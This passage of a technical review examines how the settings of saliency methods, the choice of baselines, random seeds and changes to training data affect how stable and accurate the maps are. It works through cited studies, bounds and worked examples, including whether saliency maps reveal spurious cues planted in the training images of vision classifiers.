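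The plain gradient has no settings, so it served as a comparison for SmoothGrad and for three methods that alter the image and record how the prediction responds. In the sliding-patch method, a blank square moves across the image, and the score at each position i is the drop in probability:

```
score_i = p_c(x) − p_c(x with the patch at i)
```

For images, LIME makes its perturbed copies by hiding random sets of superpixels, which are groups of similar neighbouring pixels. Meaningful Perturbation searches for a mask m, with a value between 0 and 1 for each pixel, that lowers the probability while blurring as little of the image as possible. Apart from terms that keep the mask smooth, it solves

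```
minimise over m:   λ · Σ_i m_i + p_c( (1 − m) ⊙ x + m ⊙ blur(x) )
```

where λ is the penalty for blurring.

Bansal and colleagues changed one setting at a time and compared each new map with a reference map of the same image. The average structural similarity was as follows, with 1 meaning identical maps:

| Setting | GoogLeNet | Robust GoogLeNet | ResNet-50 | Robust ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
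| SmoothGrad: 50 samples against 100 to 800 | 0.64 | 0.96 | 0.79 | 0.98 |
| Patch width: 53 pixels against 52 and 54 | 0.92 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| Patch width: 29 pixels against 5 to 53 | 0.62 | 0.65 | 0.82 | 0.69 |
| LIME: random seed | 0.59 | 0.71 | 0.56 | 0.67 |
| Meaningful Perturbation: random seed | 0.74 | 0.96 | 0.72 | 0.95 |

LIME's maps changed a great deal between seeds, although the seed determines only which superpixels LIME hides in each sample. The maps still had similar edges, according to the HOG measure, probably because every seed used the same superpixel boundaries.

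### Insertion scores and the effect of averaging

Two maps can differ in many pixels and still highlight the important parts of an image equally well, so Bansal and colleagues also measured accuracy in three ways. The localisation error measures how badly a map locates the main object. The Insertion score is the area under the curve of the class probability as the original pixels are added to a blank image, starting with those the map ranks highest. It is high if the first few pixels are enough for the network to recognise the class. The Deletion score is calculated by removing pixels in the same order, and a lower score is better.

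For example, suppose an image has four regions, and adding them in a map's order changes the probability from 0 to 0.6, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.9. The Insertion score is 0.69. If another map ranks the regions in reverse and the probability goes from 0 to 0, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.9, the score is 0.21.

Changing the number of superpixels in LIME varied the Insertion score 130.5 times as much as changing the seed did. For Meaningful Perturbation, changing the blur radius varied the score 16.6 times as much as changing the seed, and changing the number of iterations varied it 74 times as much. In their introduction, Bansal and colleagues put such differences much lower, at up to ten times.

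These ratios compare averages over the whole dataset, which makes the seed look less important than it is for a single map. If a seed raises the score for some images and lowers it for others, the changes mostly cancel in the average. For a single image, changing LIME's seed moved the Insertion score by a standard deviation of about 0.043. If these changes are independent across 1,735 images, the average moves by only

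```
0.043 / √1735 ≈ 0.001
```

The effect of the superpixels on the average would then be about 130.5 · 0.001, or 0.14, which is about three times the seed's effect on a single image rather than 130 times. The same calculation for Meaningful Perturbation gives 0.06 for the number of iterations and 0.014 for the blur radius, compared with 0.034 for the seed on a single image. These settings could have larger effects on single images, because some of their effects may also cancel in the average. But the seed still matters to a doctor who looks at one patient's map.

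A tiny change in a setting can also change a map's measured accuracy more than the map itself. Changing the patch width by one pixel left the maps for GoogLeNet and ResNet-50 nearly the same, but the localisation error varied by about a quarter of its average value. This may be because localisation tests often draw a box around the highest scores and count it as right or wrong, so a slight shift in the box can reverse the result.

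### Networks trained to resist adversarial noise

SmoothGrad and Meaningful Perturbation produced much more stable maps for the robust networks. These maps' scores on the three accuracy measures also varied 2.4 times less on average across the tested settings. A robust network's gradient changes less when the image changes slightly, so SmoothGrad has less noise to average out.

The advantage was inconsistent for LIME and the sliding patch. When the patch width changed a lot, the robust ResNet-50's maps were less similar to each other than the ordinary one's. Bansal and colleagues suggest that the robust networks had learned to resist small changes to individual pixels, but not the removal of whole regions.

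The stability came with lower accuracy. The robust networks classified 51 and 56 per cent of ImageNet's validation images correctly, compared with 69 and 76 per cent for the ordinary ones.

Bansal and colleagues warn that smoothing can hide differences between networks. As they increased the number of SmoothGrad samples, the maps of the ordinary ResNet-50 became up to 1.4 times as similar to the gradient maps of the robust one. Part of this increase may be harmless, because noise lowers structural similarity and removing it can reveal features the networks share.

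### Sampling error and different questions

More computation would remove some of the variation between maps. SmoothGrad and LIME estimate their scores from n random samples. If θ stands for all the other settings, then

```
map_n(θ, seed) = map(θ) + error,   typical size of the error ∝ 1/√n
```

The seed affects only the sampling error. Going from 50 samples to 800 should reduce this error to a quarter, and with enough samples all seeds give nearly the same map. A user can check this by running several seeds, then repeating the runs with four times as many samples, which should halve the differences between seeds.

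The number of superpixels, the patch width and SmoothGrad's noise level are part of θ. Changing them changes map(θ) itself, however many samples the user takes. Two maps made with different settings can both be correct, because they measure different properties of the network.

Bansal and colleagues illustrate this with a tennis ball on a black background. When the ball was 84 pixels wide, patches of up to 29 pixels gave a blank map, because the network still recognised the ball when a small part was hidden. When the ball was 19 pixels wide, larger patches made the highlighted area larger than the ball. A patch of width p touches a ball of width b at p + b − 1 positions in a row, so a 53-pixel patch touches the 19-pixel ball at 71. Both maps correctly show where hiding a patch of that size lowers the probability, but neither shows the ball's outline.

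The values used to fill the patch also affect the map. Schlegel and Hänsch (2026), in *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI*, varied the patches and tried five ways of filling them on a single network that finds floods in radar images, and some of the resulting maps contradicted each other. Water usually looks dark on radar, so filling a patch with the lowest pixel value can make it look like water, while filling it with the average of the dry areas makes it look like land. The map shows how the network would respond to water in that place in the first case, and to land in the second.

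Accuracy tests have the same difficulty. When Schlegel and Hänsch deleted regions by adding random noise, the network classified the noise as water, so deleting water did not remove the evidence for water. They had to replace water with the average land value and land with the average water value.

Running Meaningful Perturbation for more iterations is less certain to improve its masks. Its search can produce different masks from different starting points and may not converge. For a photograph of a couch, the ordinary ResNet-50's mask looked stable after 209 and 379 iterations but noisy after 289 and 449, while the robust network's mask converged after about ten iterations.

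### The baseline in Integrated Gradients

The baseline of Integrated Gradients also determines which question the map answers. Suppose a bank scores loan applicants with f = 3·income + 2·savings, in suitable units, and refuses anyone below 25. An applicant with an income of 4 and savings of 5 scores 22. Because the model is linear, the attribution of feature i is its weight w_i times its distance from the baseline:

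| Baseline (income, savings) | Income | Savings | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero (0, 0) | 12 | 10 | 22 |
| Average applicant (3, 1) | 3 | 8 | 11 |
| Typical successful applicant (5, 7) | −3 | −4 | −7 |

Income ranks first with the zero baseline, and savings rank first with the other two. The signs change as well. Only the last row compares the applicant with people who got a loan, which is probably the comparison a refused applicant wants.

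*Improving Interpretability in Medical Imaging Diagnosis using Adversarial Training* (2020) points out that a black baseline, common in work on diabetic eye disease, can give a lesion zero importance because the lesion's pixels hardly differ from the baseline. In a particle-physics example from *Constructing sensible baselines for Integrated Gradients* (2024), one feature ranked first with all three baselines tested, but the masses of the reconstructed jets were among the top five features with two baselines and ranked much lower with the third.

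The choice of baseline can also affect how methods compare. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) proposes a new path from the baseline to the image and evaluates it by the Insertion score minus the Deletion score. On 500 ImageNet images, ordinary Integrated Gradients scored 0.156 with a zero baseline and 0.304 with a blurred copy of the image as the baseline. The new method scored 0.189 higher than ordinary Integrated Gradients with the zero baseline, but only 0.010 higher with the blurred one. A better score does not prove that a baseline is right, because Insertion and Deletion also depend on what replaces the missing pixels.

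*Guidelines For The Choice Of The Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods* (Morasso, Dolci and colleagues, 2025) recommends using as the baseline the point closest to the input that lies both on the boundary between the classes and within the range of the data. At this point the network's output favours no class, and the short path from there to the input avoids crossing the boundary several times. In the paper's two-feature experiment, a baseline outside the data gave the two features scores with opposite signs, while one inside gave both positive scores. The paper tests the idea only on synthetic data.

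The loan model reveals a drawback. If the closest boundary point lies within the data, the attributions are

```
IG_i(x) = (f(x) − 25) · w_i² / Σ_j w_j²
```

The refused applicant gets −2.1 for income and −0.9 for savings, so income ranks first again. Every other applicant gets the same 9-to-4 split, so the attribution can't show what is unusual about this applicant. The closest point also depends on the units the bank uses for each feature.

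Another option is to average over many baselines, such as examples drawn from the training data. *FRInGe* (2026) describes this as a way to reduce the dependence on any single baseline. The user still has to choose which examples to draw from. In the linear loan model, averaging over all applicants gives the second row of the table, and averaging over successful applicants gives the third.

### Disagreement between methods, and what to report

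Users who try several methods on one prediction often get conflicting answers. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists, of whom 22 almost always used more than one method and 21 had often encountered disagreement. Their experiments with six methods, four datasets and eight models confirmed that methods often disagree. They measured this partly by comparing the k highest-ranked features of two explanations:

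```
feature agreement = (features in both top-k lists) / k
rank agreement    = (features at the same rank in both top-k lists) / k
```

In the loan example, the explanations from the zero and average baselines have a feature agreement of 0 at k = 1 and 1 at k = 2, and a rank agreement of 0 at both. Two runs of one method can therefore disagree as much as two different methods.

In an online study of 24 data scientists, 86 per cent of responses showed that the participant either resolved disagreements between explanation methods by an arbitrary rule, such as trusting a favourite method, or did not know how to resolve them. Sarpong and Commey propose a more systematic check. The user first checks that both methods explain the same output in terms of the same features, then compares their baselines and how they treat missing features. Next, the user estimates each method's sampling error by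 comparing its result with one from a run that uses more samples. Only a difference that remains after these steps counts as a substantive disagreement.

For methods that alter the image, the settings they share may matter more than the choice of method. *Segmentation and Smoothing Affect Explanation Quality More Than the Choice of Perturbation-based XAI Method for Image Explanations* (2024) compared LIME, SHAP and three other methods, and found that how the altered images were sampled generally affected the quality score more than the method did. A paper that names only the method therefore leaves out much of what determined the map.

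In a ten-item checklist, Sarpong and Commey ask researchers to report the baseline, how features are removed or altered, the number of steps or samples, and the random seeds, with variance estimates where feasible. They offer the checklist as a proposal, not an agreed standard. They consider dependence on the baseline a fault only when researchers leave the baseline unstated or present the result as the only possible one.

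Reporting these settings lets others reproduce a map, but readers still cannot tell whether the researchers tried ten settings and published the most convincing result. Schlegel and Hänsch advise comparing several settings and treating the choice of settings as part of the explanation. In the loan applicant's case, publishing the results for all three baselines would show that the ranking of income and savings depends on the baseline.

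## Changes to the training data

When a bank retrains its loan model on this year's applications, the saliency maps may change even if the seed, training settings and explanation method stay the same. One possible reason is that the best model for the new data uses the features differently. For example, if one of two identical columns starts to contain errors, the best model shifts its weight to the other column. Another possible reason is that several models are equally good on both the old and new data, and the new sample only affects which of them training reaches. Changing the order of the data can only have this second effect. Shuffling the labels removes any real relation for the model to learn.

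### Replacing one training example

Ye and Farnia (2025), in *Gaussian Smoothing in Saliency Maps*, studied how much a map depends on the particular sample of training data. They used algorithmic stability, an idea from learning theory. A training procedure is stable if replacing a single training example hardly changes the result. Let S be a training set of n examples and S′ a copy with one example replaced. The reference is the average map over all training sets of that size from the same source:

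```
e_S(x) = ‖ map_S(x) − average map(x) ‖
stability error = largest possible value of E[ e_S(x) − e_S′(x) ]
```

The expectation E covers the random choices in training, and the maximum covers all pairs S and S′, all inputs and all classes. Ye and Farnia assume that training takes T steps of stochastic gradient descent, with a step size of at most s/t at step t. They then prove

```
stability error ≤ (1 + βs)/(n − 1) · (2·s·L·L′)^p · (T·M′)^(1−p),   p = 1/(1 + βs)
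```

Here L is the fastest rate at which the training loss can change with the weights, and β is the fastest rate at which the gradient of that loss can change. The other two constants depend on the saliency method. L′ is the fastest rate at which the map can change with the weights, and M′ is an upper limit on e_S(x). For a network with k layers, they are

| Map | L′ | M′ |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 2·Q_k·R·(D_1 + … + D_(k−1)) | 2·Q_k |
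| Integrated Gradients | 4·Q_k·R²·(D_1 + … + D_(k−1)) | 4·Q_k·R |
| SmoothGrad | R·D_k/σ | 2·Q_k |

R is the largest length an input vector can have, σ is SmoothGrad's noise level, and B_i is an upper limit on the norm of layer i's weight matrix. Q_i is the product B_1·B_2···B_i, and D_i is the sum of the i products formed by leaving out a different factor of Q_i each time.

The denominator contains n − 1 because two training runs stay identical until one of them reaches the replaced example. If βs = 1 and the number of passes through the data is fixed, the bound shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n, so using four times as many examples roughly halves it. The bound for Integrated Gradients is 2R times the bound for the gradient. But multiplying by the difference between input and baseline can also make the scores themselves up to 2R times as large, so the larger bound doesn't mean that Integrated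 Gradients is less stable.

SmoothGrad's bound falls as σ rises, in proportion to 1/σ^p. Ye and Farnia's introduction describes this as an improvement by a factor of 1/σ, which is nearly right only when βs is close to zero. At βs = 1, doubling the noise lowers the bound by 29 per cent. The proof uses Stein's lemma, which expresses the average gradient through the values of the function alone:

```
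E[ ∇S_c(x + z) ] = E[ z·S_c(x + z) ] / σ²,   z drawn from N(0, σ²I)
```

If the logits of two networks differ by at most η everywhere, their SmoothGrad maps therefore differ by at most η/σ. Their plain gradients can differ by any amount, as in the example of the tiny but rapid sine wave. With σ = 0.1, adding that wave changes the SmoothGrad score by at most 0.01.

These results are worst-case upper bounds, so a smaller bound for SmoothGrad does not prove that it is more stable for a given network. The bound for the plain gradient requires a smooth activation function, which excludes ReLU.

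### Stability against fidelity

Smoothing also moves the map away from the model's own gradient. Ye and Farnia call the distance between the smoothed and unsmoothed maps the fidelity error. For gradient maps of an input with m features, they prove

```
fidelity error ≤ Q_k·(Q_1 + … + Q_(k−1)) · σ·√m
```

For Integrated Gradients, the bound is 3R + 1 times as large.

Suppose training on one sample gives the function x + sin(10x)/10 and training on another gives x − sin(10x)/10. The functions differ by at most 0.2, but their slopes at x = 0 are 2 and 0. At that point, SmoothGrad returns 1.61 and 0.39 with σ = 0.1, and 1.14 and 0.86 with σ = 0.2. More smoothing brings the scores closer together but moves each further from the slope of its own function.

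A smoothed map with a high fidelity error can still correctly show the model's average slope over a wider region. But smoothing can't make the maps of two models agree if the models rely on different features throughout that region, as 2·x1 and x1 + x2 do.

Ye and Farnia recommend choosing σ according to what the saliency map is for. Someone looking for the cause of a misclassification needs a map that is faithful to the network that made the error, while a scientist studying the phenomenon behind the data needs a stable one.

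### Networks trained on separate samples

Measuring the stability error directly would require retraining a network for every replaced example. Ye and Farnia instead trained pairs of networks on two samples with no images in common, using ResNet34 on CIFAR-10 and ResNet50 on ImageNet. As σ rose, the two networks' maps grew steadily closer to each other but further from the unsmoothed maps. Ten networks trained on ten separate parts of ImageNet showed the same pattern.

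Averaging makes all the scores smaller, which can by itself reduce the distance between maps, so comparisons that adjust for scale are more informative. For 512 ImageNet test images, Ye and Farnia calculated the structural similarity (SSIM) of two maps and the overlap between their 500 highest-scoring pixels, which is the number of pixels in both sets divided by the number in at least one. They made each smoothed map by averaging the maps for 100 noisy copies of the image, with noise of 15 per cent of the pixel range.

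| Networks compared | Map | SSIM | SSIM, smoothed | Overlap | Overlap, smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, separate samples of 500,000 images | Gradient | 0.163 | 0.227 | 0.061 | 0.122 |
| | Integrated Gradients | 0.270 | 0.326 | 0.085 | 0.163 |
| | Grad-CAM | 0.872 | 0.846 | 0.110 | 0.158 |
| ResNet50, different training recipes | Gradient | 0.150 | 0.179 | 0.050 | 0.092 |
| | Integrated Gradients | 0.259 | 0.294 | 0.072 | 0.141 |
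| ResNet50 and Swin-T | Gradient | 0.095 | 0.140 | 0.025 | 0.068 |
| Swin-T and ConvNeXt-T | Integrated Gradients | 0.268 | 0.242 | 0.053 | 0.121 |

Swin-T and ConvNeXt-T are newer image architectures. An overlap of 0.061 means two gradient maps share about 57 of their top 500 pixels, and 0.122 means about 109. Two random sets of 500 pixels would share about five. Smoothing nearly doubled the number of shared pixels, but almost four fifths of the top pixels still differed.

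The experiment can't show how much of the difference comes from the data. The networks trained on separate samples probably also differed in their starting weights and the order of their training images, and Ye and Farnia did not compare them with pairs trained on the same sample from different seeds. The two ResNet50 networks trained with different recipes both used ImageNet's standard training set, yet their maps were no more alike than those of the networks trained on separate samples. So maps can disagree this much even when the networks are trained on the same images.

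Grad-CAM's high SSIM of 0.87 may also overstate how similar its maps are. Ye and Farnia displayed the maps as coloured overlays on the photograph, and their settings suggest they calculated SSIM from these overlays. If so, part of the score comes from comparing the photograph with itself. The overlap of the top pixels was only 0.110.

### Retraining after the data shift

If a bank refuses a loan and gives low income as the main reason, the applicant may work to raise their income. By the time they reapply, the bank may have retrained its model, and credit score may now matter most. *On Minimizing the Impact of Dataset Shifts on Actionable Explanations* (Meyer, Ley and colleagues, 2023) examines what determines how much an explanation changes after such retraining.

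Their theory has two steps. The first limits how far the weights move, from θ₁ on the old data to θ₂ on the new data:

```
‖θ₂ − θ₁‖ ≤ √( K·d / γ ) + C
```

The distance d between the datasets is the average distance between their examples when paired as closely as possible. K is the fastest rate at which the first model's loss changes with its input, and γ is the strength of weight decay, a penalty on the squares of the weights. C is small if both models reach about the same training loss.

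Moving the examples by an average of d raises the old model's loss by at most K·d. Because of the penalty, the loss at a distance r from the new optimum is at least γ·r² above the minimum. If the old weights have a loss only slightly above that minimum, they must therefore be close to the new optimum. The argument requires that the loss without the penalty does not curve downwards near the new optimum, which is not guaranteed for a neural network.

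The second step limits how far the gradient map moves when the weights do. For a network with one hidden layer and standard normal inputs,

```
average change in the map ≤ ( ‖θ‖ + κ·φ(θ) ) · ‖θ₂ − θ₁‖
φ(θ) = √( Σ_ij (v_j·u_ij)² )
```

where u_ij is the weight from input i to hidden unit j, v_j is the weight from that unit to the output, and the terms in θ are averages along the line from θ₁ to θ₂. The constant κ limits the curvature of the activation function. Softplus, log(1 + exp(κz))/κ, is a rounded version of ReLU that bends more gently when κ is small. For ReLU itself κ is infinite, so the bound says nothing.

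Weight decay can matter a lot when two features are nearly equal. Suppose a linear model has to predict 2 for the input (1, 1) and 2.02 for (1.01, 0.99). The only perfect fit has the weights (2, 0). If a small measurement error changes the second input to (0.99, 1.01), the only perfect fit is (0, 2), and the saliency map reverses. With squared error and weight decay of γ = 0.01, the weights are about (1.01, 0.99) before the change and (0.99, 1.01) after it, with an error of 0.02 on one example.

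### Measured effects of the training choices

Meyer and colleagues tested these predictions on neural networks with five layers of 50 units. One task used countries' health and economic figures to predict whether life expectancy was above the global median. They trained a network on data from before 2012, then retrained it from the same starting weights on data from all years. They measured agreement as the share of top features that stayed at the top after retraining and kept their sign.

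| Activation and weight decay | Test accuracy after retraining (%) | Change in gradient | Agreement, gradient | Agreement, SmoothGrad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU, γ = 0 | 93.7 | 0.295 | 0.63 | 0.94 |
| ReLU, γ = 0.001 | 93.7 | 0.150 | 0.64 | 0.94 |
| ReLU, γ = 0.01 | 92.5 | 0.003 | 0.73 | 0.95 |
| Softplus, κ = 10, γ = 0.001 | 93.2 | 0.102 | 0.72 | 0.95 |
| Softplus, κ = 5, γ = 0.001 | 92.6 | 0.076 | 0.77 | 0.95 |

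Stronger weight decay and lower curvature both made the gradient maps more stable but reduced accuracy by about one percentage point. With stronger weight decay, the change in the gradient fell almost a hundredfold, but this overstates the improvement, since agreement rose only from 0.63 to 0.73. Weight decay shrinks the weights and therefore the gradients, and scaling two maps down by the same factor reduces the difference between their values without making their patterns more similar.

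For ReLU with γ = 0.001, fine-tuning the old network on the new data instead of starting again reduced the change in the weights from 3.50 to 1.53, but reduced the change in the gradient only from 0.150 to 0.122. The distance between two networks' weights is therefore a poor predictor of the distance between their maps.

Stability varied more between explanation methods than between training choices. On HELOC, a set of loan applications with 23 features, Meyer and colleagues retrained networks after adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to the training data. The five highest-ranked features and their signs stayed the same for 1 per cent of applicants with the gradient, 7 per cent with LIME, 9 per cent with SHAP and 90 per cent with SmoothGrad. Meyer and colleagues attribute most of LIME's instability to its own sampling error. SmoothGrad's figure would mean less if the smoothing were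 so wide that every applicant got nearly the same map. One could check this by comparing the maps of different applicants under one model, as Black and colleagues did for plain gradients.

On HELOC, higher learning rates, smaller batches and longer training of the first network made the gradients less stable. Meyer and colleagues suggest that more or larger steps let the two training runs diverge further. Both runs began with the same weights, so some of the similarity after short training may come from those weights rather than from the data. Limiting the complexity of decision trees and related models had mixed effects.

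Meyer and colleagues advise practitioners to use softplus with as little curvature as possible, apply the strongest weight decay that does not reduce accuracy, and fine-tune rather than retrain.

### When the new data require a different model

Whether a saliency map should stay the same depends on how the training data changed. Two random samples of ImageNet come from the same source, so switching between them is no reason for a network to rely on different features. Apart from errors due to the limited size of each sample, any difference between the resulting networks comes from training reaching different solutions that fit about equally well.

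Noise in the features looks like an equally neutral change, but it isn't. For a linear model with squared error, adding independent noise of variance σ² to every feature has the average effect

```
E[ (w·(x + ε) − y)² ] = (w·x − y)² + σ²·‖w‖²
```

Adding noise to the features is the same as penalising the squared weights. With two equal features, the noisy data therefore favour weights close to (1, 1), because averaging two noisy measurements reduces the error. The noise in the HELOC experiment could therefore have changed which model was best.

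The life-expectancy data could also contain a real change, if the causes of long life differed after 2012. A simple check is to test the old model on the new data. If the old model predicts as well as the retrained one, the new data didn't require a new model, and a different map reflects a choice between similarly good models. If the old model does clearly worse, the map may need to change, and training choices that keep the map stable could leave the bank with an outdated model.

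### A false cue in the training data

Some changes to the data demonstrably alter what a network relies on. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) planted a false cue in the training images and tested whether saliency maps reveal it. They describe an engineer who receives a network for diagnosing arthritis and doesn't know that it relies on a hospital's tag in the X-rays.

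They used hand X-rays sorted into five age groups, knee X-rays sorted into five grades of arthritis, and photographs of ten dog breeds. The cue was a hospital tag, vertical stripes or a blurred background, and it appeared only in the training images of one class. For the hand X-rays, for instance, they pasted the tag onto images of children before puberty.

To check whether a network had learned the cue, Adebayo and colleagues added it to images that the network had assigned to other classes, and measured how often the prediction switched to the cue's class. They counted a network as reliant on the cue if this happened more than 85 per cent of the time, and as normal if it happened less than 10 per cent of the time for each of the three cues. The test therefore shows whether the altered data influenced the predictions, and the remaining question is whether a user can see that influence in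 the maps.

They compared maps by SSIM. For the hand X-rays, the averages were

| Comparison | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients | Guided Backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tag: reliant network's map and the tag's location | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Tag: normal network's map and the tag's location | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Tag: both networks' maps of untagged images | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
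| Blur: reliant network's map and the blurred area | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.13 |
| Blur: both networks' maps of unblurred images | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.64 |

The first two rows use tagged images. An engineer who suspects the tag and looks at such images will see it highlighted in the map of a network that relies on it. But a normal network's map highlights the tag almost as much, so the highlight is weak evidence that the network uses the tag. No method reliably marked the blur, even for an engineer who knows about it.

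Even a correct saliency map of an untagged image can fail to show that a network responds to a tag, so an engineer who doesn't suspect a tag and looks only at untagged images may miss the problem. Suppose a network adds ReLU(t − 0.5) to the logit of a class, where t is the brightness of the tag. The gradient of the logit with respect to t is 1 when the tag is present (t = 1) and 0 when it is absent (t = 0), although adding a tag would raise the logit. Integrated Gradients with a black baseline also correctly gives t a score of zero on an untagged image.

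The low SSIM values for untagged images show that the gradient maps of the two kinds of network differed. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that this difference didn't reveal the cue, but their comparison lacks a baseline, since two normal networks trained from different seeds may also have dissimilar maps. The team trained five networks of each kind, so they could have measured how much the maps of normal networks differ from each other.

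### What people noticed

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. The scale ran from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Only some participants learned in advance that the classifier might rely on false cues. Besides SmoothGrad, the study tested a ranking of influential training images and TCAV, which measures how strongly a class score responds to a concept the user defines with example images.

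For classifiers that relied on a cue, the median ratings were

| Explanation | Not warned | Warned |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 3 | 3 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 3 | 2 |

Only the participants who had a warning and used TCAV tended to reject the classifier. Participants who saw SmoothGrad without a warning rated the classifier one point lower than those who saw no explanation, a difference the study marks as statistically significant. But a rating of 3 indicates only doubt, and would not necessarily keep a faulty model out of a hospital.

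### Information that people cannot see

In *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) object that SSIM is a poor measure of whether a map contains information about a cue. In a simulation with simple shapes, an ideal map that marked only the cue scored 1.000 for similarity to the correct answer, but a map of pure noise scored 0.965.

They proposed training a classifier to tell from a single map whether the network behind it relies on a cue. For each cue, they trained 100 networks that relied on it and 100 normal ones, all from different starting weights. They trained the classifier on maps from 70 networks of each kind and tested it on maps from the other 30. Because the starting weights varied within both groups, the classifier had to find something that the reliant networks shared, whereas the one in the chest X-ray study could succeed merely by recognising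 individual networks.

On dSprites, a set of simple artificial shapes, the classifier was right for 80 per cent of the maps when the cue was a small square, 83 per cent for a stripe and 72 per cent for noise. Guessing would give 50 per cent. Even for images that belonged to the cue's class but did not contain the cue, it was right for 84 to 90 per cent. The maps therefore contained traces of the altered data, although Cardozo and colleagues say people often can't see them.

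This doesn't yet help the engineer with the arthritis network. The researchers trained the classifier on 140 networks they had already labelled as reliant on the cue or normal, and tested it on the same cue. To build such a classifier, the engineer would have to know what the cue might be, and then it would be easier to paste a tag onto some X-rays and see whether the diagnosis changes.
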